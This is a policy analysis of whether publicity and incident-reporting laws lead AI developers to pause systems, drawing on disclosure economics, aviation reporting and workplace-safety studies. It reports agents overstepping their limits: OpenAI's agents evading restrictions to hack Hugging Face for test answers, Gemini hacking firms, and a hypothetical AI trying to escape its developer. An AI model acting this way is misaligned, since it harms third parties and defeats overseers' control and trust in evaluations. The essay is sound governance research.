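A manager who has all the facts may still hesitate to order a pause, because it would be hard to prove afterward that the pause was right. People would see the pause, but no harm would follow whether the danger was real or the warning was a false alarm.

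If one of 20 such warnings would have led to a serious incident, a manager who stops every time causes 20 visible delays and prevents one incident that nobody sees. A manager who never stops has 19 apparent successes and one serious incident, and may have changed jobs by the time it happens, so the cautious manager may have the worse reputation despite having done far more good.

Publicity can make a company more reluctant to stop work on an AI system. When a stop is public, investors, customers and politicians can all demand a justification, and the company's lawyers may not want to publish the evidence for it. If investigators never wrote their findings down, there may be little to publish. A manager who expects these problems will prefer a quiet, limited step, such as closing one test, to a pause that everyone notices. But a publicised incident also shows the harm that carrying on can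 do, which is how public records are supposed to help justify a stop. The overall effect depends on whether people more easily notice an unnecessary stop or a failure to stop when needed.

In some fields the asymmetry is reversed. Critics of drug regulators have long argued that officials approve new medicines too slowly because a dangerous drug has identifiable victims, while the people harmed by a delay are hard to identify. AI regulators could become similarly cautious after an incident with many identifiable victims. Most control incidents from 2026, such as the false Philadelphia tip, were unlikely to have this effect.

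### Competition and habituation

Publicity could change little even if no one hides anything. A developer may investigate an incident thoroughly, publish a full account and then continue as before because stopping would help its competitors.

In the earlier example, a manager could stop a run for $10 million, and a competitor's scandal raised the expected cost of continuing from $4.5 million to $12.5 million, which was enough to change the manager's decision. If a delay would also send $30 million worth of business to a competitor, stopping would cost $40 million. The manager would then continue both before and after the scandal, because publicity would not raise the expected cost of continuing above the cost of stopping.

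If all the leading developers stopped together, customers would have no competitor to switch to and the extra $30 million would disappear. Publicity could help bring about a joint stop, because every competitor learns of a public incident at about the same time. OpenAI representatives have told reporters that the company discussed a pause with others, including Anthropic and Google, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 27 September. Such talks suggest that developers see competition as an obstacle to stopping, but they fall well short of an agreement to stop.

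Repetition may weaken the response further, because people react less to something as it becomes familiar (habituation). Journalists give less space to the tenth rogue agent than to the first, and officials who cleared their schedules for an early incident may leave a later one to an assistant. Some of this is boredom, but people can also have a sensible reason to worry less.

Frequent disclosure of minor incidents can make intervention less likely, even when the disclosures are truthful and officials reason correctly. Suppose a minister thinks it equally likely that control incidents are harmless or that each one carries a 5 per cent chance of serious harm. The minister then hears of 30 incidents, roughly the number of company accounts that TechRadar counted between July and October 2026, and none of them causes serious harm. If each incident carried a 5 per cent chance, this would happen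 only about 21 per cent of the time. The minister should therefore lower the probability that incidents carry this risk from 50 to about 18 per cent, and would have less reason to intervene.

The calculation depends on later incidents resembling earlier ones, which is doubtful when the systems keep changing. Trout and colleagues argue that agents are becoming capable faster than they are becoming reliable, and that the worst AI incidents appear to be getting more severe. Their examples range from chatbots that invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. If they are right, 30 harmless incidents with this year's models are fairly weak evidence about next year's. The disaster policy evidence that DeLeo and colleagues reviewed also suggests that repeated experience sometimes makes governments more likely to act. Habituation is a plausible risk, but so far the case for it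 in AI depends more on reasoning than on measurement.

### The charge that alarm is good for business

People may also discount a disclosure because they distrust whoever made it. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that the most advanced American models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. When the Associated Press asked what the companies stood to gain, experts, analysts and former government evaluators said both appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Such warnings also advertise how powerful the companies' models are. Both companies needed money from investors before selling shares on the stock market, and a reputation as a cautious market leader could help them raise it.

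Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, criticized talk of threats to human existence for drawing attention away from existing dangers, such as the military use of AI. The Associated Press included uncontrolled hacking incidents among the awkward subjects that such talk pushes aside. On this account, broad warnings about the future compete with incident disclosures for attention, and a company might prefer the warnings because they require less action from it now.

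The companies rejected the charge. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI said that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". Anthropic's reply shows that it did not invent its position for the stock market listing, but a long-held position can still serve a company's interests. OpenAI's reply is stronger because a pause requires more sacrifice than a warning, though how much stronger depends on what OpenAI actually gave up.

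The charge of marketing fits some disclosures better than others. A general warning about future models can flatter a company, but an admission that its agent broke into another firm's computers is harder to explain as marketing because it invites lawsuits and investigations. A mixed motive doesn't make an account false, but suspicion can reduce a disclosure's effect whether or not it is fair. President Trump called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, and his adviser David Sacks blamed calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Officials who think this way are unlikely to order a developer to stop based on the developer's own report of a problem. They might take the same facts more seriously from a victim or an independent tester.

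### Would a warning shot be enough?

Researchers who worry about catastrophic AI were debating these questions well before 2026. They use the term "warning shot" for an early, limited AI disaster that alerts people to a larger danger. In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo asked on the forum LessWrong which warning shots were most plausible. He defined one as an event that makes a substantial share of the relevant people, such as governments and AI researchers, much more worried about the risk. An event that everybody ignores doesn't meet this definition, so it would be circular to argue that warning shots will change minds, and more useful to ask how often alarming events do.

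In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, saw little reason to expect governments to respond adequately to an AI disaster. He pointed out that the COVID-19 pandemic had killed millions of people without leading governments to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists deliberately make pathogens more dangerous. He considered such a ban easier to achieve than effective action on AI, because much less money depends on the research. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* is more hopeful, arguing that policymakers are waiting for a crisis and may act once it comes.

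The comparison is imperfect because scientists still dispute whether laboratory research had anything to do with the pandemic, so people who agreed that it was terrible could disagree about what it was a warning against. An AI incident with good logs could have a much clearer cause. That advantage would disappear if developers had stopped keeping good logs, which is one way a chilling effect could produce the inaction that Soares expects.

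Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research organisation Redwood Research, raised similar doubts about companies in *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024). He imagined a developer that uses AI systems for most of its research and catches one of them trying to escape. Some employees would want to shut the system down. Others would answer that models often do strange things, that one case proves little about the model's aims, and that competitors would overtake the company during a pause. Shlegeris thought the developer might well keep using the system. If so, even direct evidence would not settle the disagreement, because people who already disagreed about the danger would interpret the evidence differently.

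OpenAI's pause in 2026 counts against the most pessimistic version of this argument, since a leading developer did stop some of its most valuable work after its agents misbehaved. However, Shlegeris was imagining a company that depended on its AI systems for almost everything, which would make stopping far more expensive. A temporary pause is also easier than giving up a system permanently.

If publicity changes little, we would expect developers to keep testing their systems and recording what they find, but to respond to a given warning in much the same way before and after a scandal. They would halt development or deployment mainly when competitors did or a government compelled them. Later incidents of the same kind would produce less reaction than earlier ones, and a victim's account would influence officials more than a similar one from a company about to sell shares. This view would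 be less plausible if developers began to halt earlier, over warnings no worse than those they used to ignore, while their competitors carried on.

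## How mandatory and voluntary reporting change the incentives

A developer that finds a fault in its logs will weigh the consequences of disclosing it against those of keeping quiet, and a reporting law can change both. A third view of publicity starts from this point. Its supporters accept that exposure can make firms more careful or more secretive, and argue that the outcome depends largely on who must report, to whom, how soon, and what happens to those who do. If they are right, one law could lead a developer to search its logs and stop a faulty system, while another with heavier fines could lead the same developer to stop searching.

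### When silence gives a firm away

In 1981, separate papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave economists a reason to think that mandatory disclosure laws might be unnecessary. They showed that sellers who can prove the quality of a product will tend to reveal it even when it is mediocre, because customers will assume that a silent seller has something worse to hide. The result is known as "unravelling", since each disclosure makes the sellers who stay silent look more suspicious.

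Suppose ten AI developers had between zero and nine incidents last year, with a different number at each. Each developer must either publish its true count with proof or say nothing. If all ten said nothing, the public would assume the average of 4.5 for each. The five developers with four or fewer would look better if they published, so they do. The public then knows that the silent five had between five and nine incidents, an average of seven, so the developers with five and six publish too. The average for the remaining three is eight, so the developer with seven publishes, and then the one with eight does. Only the developer with nine gains nothing by publishing, and by then everybody can work out its number.

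Voluntary reporting leads all developers to publish their incident counts only if publishing does not hurt them, outsiders can check the counts, and everybody knows that each developer has counted. The first condition does not hold for AI developers, because a candid account of an incident can help the people who sue them. Ronald Dye studied the third condition in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). He showed that if outsiders cannot tell whether a firm has any information, firms with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for firms with no news.

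If the example also included ten developers that had never counted their incidents, with the same range as the first ten, the public couldn't tell them from developers that had counted and were keeping quiet. Developers that knew they had five incidents or fewer would still publish, but the four with six to nine would stay silent, as would the ten that hadn't counted. Those 14 would average about 5.4 incidents each, so the public would assume 5.4 for any silent developer, and the one with nine would look much better than it should. If only one developer had failed to count, only two of those that had counted, the ones with eight and nine incidents, would stay silent, so developers with the worst records benefit when others don't count their incidents.

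The AI industry looks much more like Dye's case than like Grossman's and Milgrom's. Anthropic's first scan of its transcripts missed an incident, and OpenAI expected to spend months on its logs, so a developer that reports nothing may not have found anything yet. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, that Google did not tell the public its Gemini model had hacked three companies until *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. Few people are likely to have taken Google's earlier silence as a sign of an incident.

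A law requiring developers to keep logs and let auditors search them could make their silence more informative, because few would then be ignorant of their own incidents. But if the resulting reports went just to a regulator, only the regulator would learn which firms had been silent. Dye treated a firm's ignorance as luck, whereas an AI developer can choose to remain ignorant, and a badly designed law can make that its most attractive option.

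### How a penalty can discourage looking

The following figures are illustrative. A developer's system has a fault that has already caused an incident, but nobody has noticed. Disclosing the incident would cost the developer 10 in lawsuits, lost customers and staff time. If the developer says nothing, there is a 0.3 probability that someone exposes the incident later, which would cost it 20. Finding the fault early saves the developer 3, whether or not it discloses the incident, because early repairs are cheaper.

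Once the developer has found the fault, hiding it has an expected cost of 0.3 × 20, or 6. Disclosing it costs 10, so the developer hides it. Suppose a new law adds a penalty of 15 for any firm that knew about an incident and concealed it. The expected cost of hiding the fault rises to 0.3 × (20 + 15), or 10.5, so a developer that knows about the fault will disclose it.

But the developer must first decide whether to look. If it never looks, it cannot be guilty of knowing concealment, so it still expects to lose 6. If it looks and reports, it loses 10 from disclosure but saves 3, for a net loss of 7, so it does better not to look. A safe harbour, which protects firms that report in good faith, could correct this. If it reduced the loss from disclosure to 5, the net loss from looking and reporting would fall to 2, making it the best choice.

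| Expected cost to the developer | No reporting law | Penalty for concealment | Penalty and safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not look | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Look and hide | 3 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Look and report | 7 | 7 | 2 |

The second row includes the saving of 3 from early repair. Without any law, the developer looks for the fault, repairs it and tells nobody. This removes the fault but makes it harder for others to learn from it. The penalty alone makes matters worse, because the developer leaves the fault in place. Its engineers also have no evidence for stopping the system. A legislator who checked only how firms treat known faults would think the penalty had worked.

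In this example, a safe harbour that lowered the cost of disclosure to 5 would work without any penalty, since looking and reporting (2) would already be better for the developer than looking and hiding (3). With weaker protection, the penalty matters. If disclosure cost 8, a developer would look and hide without the penalty, but look and report with it. Legislators who are reluctant to excuse firms can therefore offer a weaker safe harbour if they increase the penalty for concealment.

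A rule could also punish failure to look. In the middle column, adding more than 1 to the expected cost of not looking would make looking and reporting the choice with the lowest expected cost. Arnold and Llerena identify the same problem in real laws. If a company has to report only what it finds in a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company gains by doing a careless one or none. They recommend setting minimum requirements, and letting companies combine and anonymise their reports so that none suffers for having looked.

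The rules matter less when outsiders are likely to notice an incident anyway. In the example, with no law, a developer loses less by disclosing an incident than by concealing it once the probability of exposure passes one half. A developer whose agent has broken into a company with good security is probably past that point, so reporting laws should have the most effect on incidents that stay inside a developer's computers. The example leaves out the cost of looking for incidents, which for a large developer includes computing time and skilled staff, and which makes not looking more attractive.

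### Protected reporting in aviation

Aviation regulators have used safe harbours for decades. The best known is the American Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1975 and had received more than two million reports by 2023, as Wei and Heim note. Pilots and other aviation workers use it to report incidents, mostly ones in which nobody was hurt. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine pilots and suspend their licences, but it gave control of the system to NASA, which has no power over them. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use them to punish anyone.

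According to TinyFish (2026), a technology company's newsletter, the FAA waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days, and NASA returns a slip as proof of the report. The protection does not cover criminal offences, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders. An AI scheme with the same limits would cover many near misses and minor control incidents, but probably not an attack that damaged another company.

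A Danish law passed in 2001 required air traffic controllers and pilots to report incidents and allowed the state to punish those who did not. In return, people who reported within 72 hours escaped penalties unless the case involved an accident, sabotage or substance abuse, and anyone who broke the promised confidentiality faced punishment. According to Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the scheme and 980 in its first year. The number of incidents is very unlikely to have risen 65-fold in that time, so most of these events must have gone unreported before. The law resembles the last column of the table because it penalised people who failed to report and protected those who did.

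Neither figure measures how many accidents the reports prevented, but Wei and Heim cite research finding that ASRS regularly alerts the industry to hazards and has brought out information unavailable elsewhere. They also describe a similar confidential scheme, set up by the Federal Railroad Administration and again run by NASA, that failed. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. A trusted recipient and a promise of confidentiality were not enough to persuade most railways to take part. ASRS may have fared better because the FAA involved the aviation industry early in its design.

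AI developers differ from pilots in ways that would weaken such a scheme. A pilot mainly fears a penalty from the FAA, which the FAA can waive. A developer also fears lawsuits from victims, and only a legislature or the courts could limit those, which would hurt the victims. Removing names also protects one pilot among many thousands much better than one frontier developer among a handful. Readers of an anonymous report about agents that attacked a host of AI models could guess whose agents they were. Wei and Heim add that competition in AI may discourage sharing, and that some other FAA schemes depend on labour unions, which are rare at AI companies.

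Voluntary AI schemes have so far adopted little of this protection. TinyFish examines SAFE, a proposed framework for incidents involving AI agents that had the support of more than 120 organisations and was still open for comments in August 2026. It lists nine categories of evidence that companies should preserve, such as instructions, permissions and records of what the agent did. But companies would report to the alliance behind it rather than to an independent body, and they would have no formal safe harbour for what they disclosed. SAFE could help companies that already want to report, but it gives others little incentive to start.

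### Hybrid schemes and the fear of secrecy

Mandatory reporting and protected voluntary reporting collect different information, so many researchers would use both. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes that the law require companies to report certain incidents, that people and organisations report others voluntarily under clear guidelines, and that journalists, watchdogs and the general public have their own channel. An independent agency would investigate the causes of significant incidents. Dixon and Frase drew on experience in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. In healthcare, dependence on voluntary reports had led to missed incidents and to data that researchers could not compare.

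Wei and Heim suggest a similar arrangement because they think learning and accountability need opposite designs. A regulator could run one system to hold firms accountable, while a body with no power to punish ran another for learning. Legal duties do lead firms to report, and Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers complying with such duties supply 90 per cent of the reports in MedWatch, the central database of the US Food and Drug Administration. But these duties usually cover only severe harm, and a system that collected only those cases would miss most of the warnings. In one hospital study, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 per cent caused major harm.

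Kolt, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and colleagues make a similar proposal for reports to several audiences. Developers themselves favour keeping mandatory and voluntary reports apart. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, warned in an issue brief that firms will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It wants legal duties to cover precisely defined events and voluntary exchange to cover near misses and early warnings, because broad duties could discourage firms from reporting them voluntarily.

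The Forum's members have an obvious interest in narrow duties, but the worked example suggests that their worry about penalties is reasonable. Their own information sharing is harder to assess. In March 2025, members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and to use what they received only for safety and security. The Forum reports that this led to "concrete safety and security improvements" in its first year but doesn't say what they were, so outsiders cannot tell whether any member stopped a system because of something another had shared.

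Critics of confidential reporting worry that the confidentiality that persuades firms to report also shields them from public pressure. Journalists can't ask about an incident they have never heard of, and a secret report can't become a focusing event. Arnold and Llerena accept the need for confidentiality, but they find it confusing that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about developers' internal use of AI. They argue that a report about a national security threat is of little use if it stays in a state agency in Illinois. They would also let governments warn the public and vulnerable companies where appropriate.

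Wei and Heim mention two related dangers. A regulator may avoid asking for reports that could make it look bad, and the friendly relationship with industry that the FAA's schemes depend on could, in AI, lead the regulator to serve the industry's interests. Making reports public partly guards against both, because outsiders can see when a regulator has received a serious report and done nothing.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends that California combine incident reporting with information for the public and protection for whistleblowers. The report also uses "safe harbour" in another sense, to mean legal protection for independent researchers who test a developer's models. Protecting researchers makes faults more likely to be exposed, whereas protecting developers that report incidents makes disclosure less risky for them. Both can make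 hiding a fault less attractive, so a legislature worried about excusing developers could start by protecting researchers.

The harm from keeping an incident report secret depends on who has to act on it. A developer can pause training, and a competitor can learn from the technical details, without the public knowing. A government that wants to order a stop will usually need public support and may have to defend the order in court, and a confidential report is of limited help with either. Hybrid schemes could keep the first report confidential and require a public account later, once the developer has repaired the fault. No American state law passed so far does this for individual incidents.

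### What the existing laws require

The main American laws come from California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53 (2025) came first. New York then rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to resemble it, through the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. All three laws share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They apply to developers of frontier models, which the California and New York texts define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

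The three laws define a reportable "critical safety incident" in identical terms. It can take any of four forms:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. This means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, through help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain unsupervised crimes or cyberattacks, or a model's escape from control.
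- The developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two incident-reporting duties in the European Union's AI Act. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Both use the term "serious incident", which includes death, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights.

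| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Reports exempt from public-records requests; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
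| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services; another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Reports exempt from public-records requests; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Same | 72 hours from learning of it; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General; police or safety authority in the 24-hour cases | Redacted yearly audit reports from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
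| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | EU AI Office | Confidentiality rules bind the authorities | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | National authority, or the AI Office if the provider also made the underlying general-purpose model | Confidentiality rules bind the authorities | Set by national law |

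Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, summarises the Illinois penalties and audits, and Illinois Senate Democrats confirm the deadlines and recipients. The European dates in the table are less settled than they appear. Article 73 formally applied from 2 August 2026, but amendments have postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as Pustozerova and colleagues explain.

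The event that starts a reporting deadline may matter more than the deadline's length. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that has not examined its logs has no deadline to miss. New York's deadline is shorter, and the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls it a marked departure from California's. It also starts when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This makes it harder to delay reporting by leaving an inquiry unfinished, but it doesn't require the developer to begin one. Even if the false Philadelphia tip had qualified as a reportable incident, neither deadline would have shortened the 72 days that passed before Anthropic found it.

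Other parts of the laws do encourage developers to look for incidents. The California and New York laws both require a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. A developer that breaks its own framework can face the same penalties as one that fails to report. But the developer writes the framework, so it largely decides how hard it must look. Illinois goes further by requiring an independent audit each year. If the auditors check whether a developer searches its logs properly, it would be harder for the developer to remain unaware of incidents, a change that both Dye's result and the worked example support.

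The American penalties are small. They apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of revenue. In the worked example, a developer would report a known fault only if the penalty was at least about two-thirds of the cost of exposure. At that ratio, a $1 million fine would be enough only if exposure would cost the developer about $1.5 million or less. The European maximum for a company with $500 million in revenue would be at least 15 times as large. California's bill originally had a maximum of $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. According to the same analysis, amendments removed risk assessments for internally used models from public disclosure and made the summaries confidential.

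Neither the California nor the New York law contains a safe harbour like aviation's. Exempting a report from public-records requests keeps it from journalists, but no provision reduces a developer's penalty for breaking another law if it reports promptly, or stops a victim from using the same facts in court. Reporting therefore protects a developer somewhat from publicity but hardly at all from liability. SB 53 gives better protection to employees responsible for managing critical safety risks, who are the closest equivalent in AI to the pilots who report to NASA. Developers may not retaliate against these employees for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

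Other developers will learn little from the reports, because California and New York ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use. The agencies may pass reports to other parts of government, but neither law lets them order a developer to stop a system because of a report. A report can therefore lead to a decisive government intervention only if another authority has the power to order it. The European duty is more closely connected to action, because Article 55 also requires developers to report possible corrective measures.

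No general federal law fills these gaps. As CNA, a Singapore news outlet, explained in September 2026, publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. All 50 states require notice of certain leaks of personal data. But a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly if it involved no data breach, effect on investors or harm to consumers.

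### Why the Hugging Face attack may have met none of the triggers

OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without being instructed to, and it is still unclear whether any of these laws required OpenAI to report it. According to Arnold and Llerena's analysis of the state definition, three of the four forms of critical safety incident require actual harm, and the attack caused no known injury and nothing close to $1 billion of damage. Only the fourth form, which covers deception, could apply, and only if the attack met all of its several conditions.

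The first condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. The agents got past OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete the company's test with stolen answers. That might meet the condition, but the public accounts in July did not make clear whether the agents had tried to mislead anyone. A lawyer for OpenAI could reasonably argue that breaking a rule is different from deceiving the person who made it.

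The condition about testing is easier to meet, because the exception for tests designed to elicit the behaviour probably does not apply. The attack happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed that evaluation to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena could tell, not to produce an attack on a real company.

Arnold and Llerena consider the requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" the hardest to meet. The attack appears to fit California's SB 53, which lists unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control as dangerous conduct. But such conduct counts only if it creates a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Someone would have to show that stealing test answers from Hugging Face made a disaster on that scale materially more likely. One could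 argue that agents able to do this could also attack a hospital or a power grid. Arnold and Llerena reply that most improvements in AI models increase what could go wrong, and that this incident was a long way from mass harm.

In any case, only California's law could have applied in July 2026, because New York's and Illinois's had not yet taken effect. According to Fischer and Presta, no such incident had clearly met the state definition by the end of November 2026.

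It is also unclear whether EU rules required OpenAI to report the attack. OpenAI did report it to the EU AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. But the attack caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property, and it probably didn't infringe anyone's fundamental rights. Fischer and Presta note that the European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but that guidance isn't legally binding. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report the attack. Other developers could conclude from the investigation that they should report more fully, or that they should first check whether they have to report at all.

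With a narrow trigger, a company that would prefer not to report can also leave open whether an incident meets the definition. The evidence needed to decide, such as whether the model intended to deceive, is often what an investigation would produce. Arnold and Llerena object that a reporting law should generate this information instead of requiring it in advance. Wei and Heim note that some state data protection laws excused companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the criminals had also taken the encryption key. In another case, a car manufacturer told American regulators that a fault was not a safety defect, and later issued a voluntary recall for it.

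Arnold and Llerena would replace the present reporting test with a broader one, based on whether an incident is likely to change what the government or public understands about the risk. An unexpected event, a sign of advanced ability in biology or hacking, or a failure of safety measures could each qualify even if it caused no harm. They argue that companies could file more reports because each one is short, and that only severe cases would need urgent notice. The rest could go into a periodic report after the company had dealt with the immediate problem.

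The Frontier Model Forum argues against broad definitions because officials who receive too many reports may overlook the serious ones, and companies will interpret vague terms differently. Both problems are real, but an agency can manage the number of reports through staffing and periodic reporting, and vague terms can be fixed with better drafting. Neither problem justifies a definition that may exclude an attack on another company by agents that had escaped their developer's limits. As the worked example shows, a broad duty has a more serious problem. Each new kind of reportable event gives developers another reason not to look for such events, unless the law also requires them to look or protects those who report.

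New York could try a broader reporting rule without passing another statute. The amended RAISE Act allows the new office to adopt regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. The office could ask developers for fuller accounts of what went wrong and what they changed. It is less clear whether it could require reports of incidents outside the statutory definition, and a developer facing a large fine or an embarrassing disclosure would have good reason to challenge such a requirement.

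## Measured effects of public disclosure in other industries

The calculations in the last section used invented costs because nobody has measured the real ones for AI developers. Researchers have had better data on other industries, where they have compared organisations that had to publish their failures with similar ones that did not. Mines and other workplaces became safer, while hospitals in two American states began to avoid the sickest heart patients.

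### Mines and their investors

Since 2000, the US Mine Safety and Health Administration has published each mine's inspections, violations and injuries on a website that few people visit. In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to repeat their serious safety citations in their financial reports. This revealed almost nothing new, but it put the records in front of investors.

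Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, used this oddity to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of new information. They compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with other mines, before and after the law, and allowed for permanent differences between mines and for changes over time. A 2016 draft, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, reports that citations per inspection hour fell by about 11 per cent relative to the comparison mines, and injuries fell by 13 per cent. However, coal mines produced less per hour worked, which raised labour costs by about 0.9 per cent of revenue.

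Some of the pressure probably came from investors. When a company had to announce that inspectors had found an imminent danger at one of its mines, its share price fell by 0.41 per cent on average. Mutual funds also cut their holdings, especially funds that promised socially responsible investment. Investors reacted more strongly to citations in company filings than to those that appeared only on the government website.

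The timing of the law makes the result harder to interpret. Congress acted after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people in April 2010, and a disaster can make mines safer without any new disclosure rule. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* found that accident rates at mines in the same state fell by between 18 and 80 per cent in the second year after a disaster. This could explain the whole result only if the explosion affected SEC-registered owners more than others. Christensen and colleagues found no difference in how the two groups had responded to fatal accidents and a new safety law in 2006. That makes a different response in 2010 less likely but does not rule it out, because Massey Energy, which owned Upper Big Branch, was itself a listed company, and public anger may have fallen more heavily on companies like it.

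Mine owners had little opportunity to improve their records by ignoring violations, because federal inspectors must visit every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. Inspectors could have helped owners by recording serious violations as minor ones, which companies did not have to report to investors, but the researchers found no rise in these unreported citations.

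### Workplaces near a publicised offender

The mine study measured what happened to firms that had to disclose. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) examined whether publicity about one employer changes the behaviour of others, which is closer to how an AI developer reacts to a competitor's scandal. In May 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, told most of its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above $40,000 ($45,000 in some regions).

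OSHA did not announce these cutoffs, and inspectors calculated penalties by formula. A factory fined $41,000 was therefore much like one fined $39,000, except that the first was more likely to appear in the local newspaper. Johnson compared later inspections at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres of each factory. Workplaces near a publicised offender had 73 per cent fewer violations.

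Johnson calculated that number indirectly, as a 2017 draft of his study shows. Officials often ignored the rule to issue a press release for fines above a cutoff, so a fine above it raised the chance of a press release by only about 26 percentage points. Workplaces near an offender fined just above the cutoff had 0.45 fewer violations than those near one fined just below it. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives an estimated reduction of about 1.7 violations for each press release OSHA issued, compared with an average of 2.36 violations in the comparison group. Johnson found nothing similar when he repeated the analysis with false cutoffs, so the direction of the effect is well supported, but its exact size is less certain.

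Serious injuries also fell. Over three years, OSHA opened about 47 per cent fewer inspections prompted by a death or several hospitalisations at workplaces near offenders fined just above the cutoff. This estimate is imprecise because such accidents are rare. The study's most quoted figure is its least stable. The 2017 draft estimated that one press release had at least as much effect on compliance as 40 extra inspections, and the published version raised that number to 210, as the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports.

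Managers seem to have reduced violations because they feared becoming the subject of a similar story, as deterrence predicts, rather than because they learned what OSHA was looking for. Learning alone would have led them to correct only the faults named in the press release, but other kinds of violation fell at least as much. Employers in different sectors, even those nearby, did not change at all.

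Bad publicity led to substantial safety improvements at workplaces in areas with strong unions, whether or not their own staff belonged to one, but not in areas where unions were weak. Johnson's explanation is that bad publicity helps workers demand safer conditions only if they already have some bargaining power.

### Data breaches and identity theft

By the end of 2009, 45 American states required organisations that lost personal data to tell the people affected. Legislators hoped that embarrassment and the cost of sending the notices would lead firms to protect data better. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, compared identity theft complaints in each state before and after its law with complaints in states that did not yet have one, using data from 2002 to 2009.

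An early version of their study, with data up to 2007, found a reduction of about 2 per cent, according to the security writer Bruce Schneier (Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*). A later draft gave 5.7 per cent, and the Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) reports a final figure of 6.1 per cent. All three estimates were reductions, but the range from 2 to 6 per cent shows how hard the effect was to detect.

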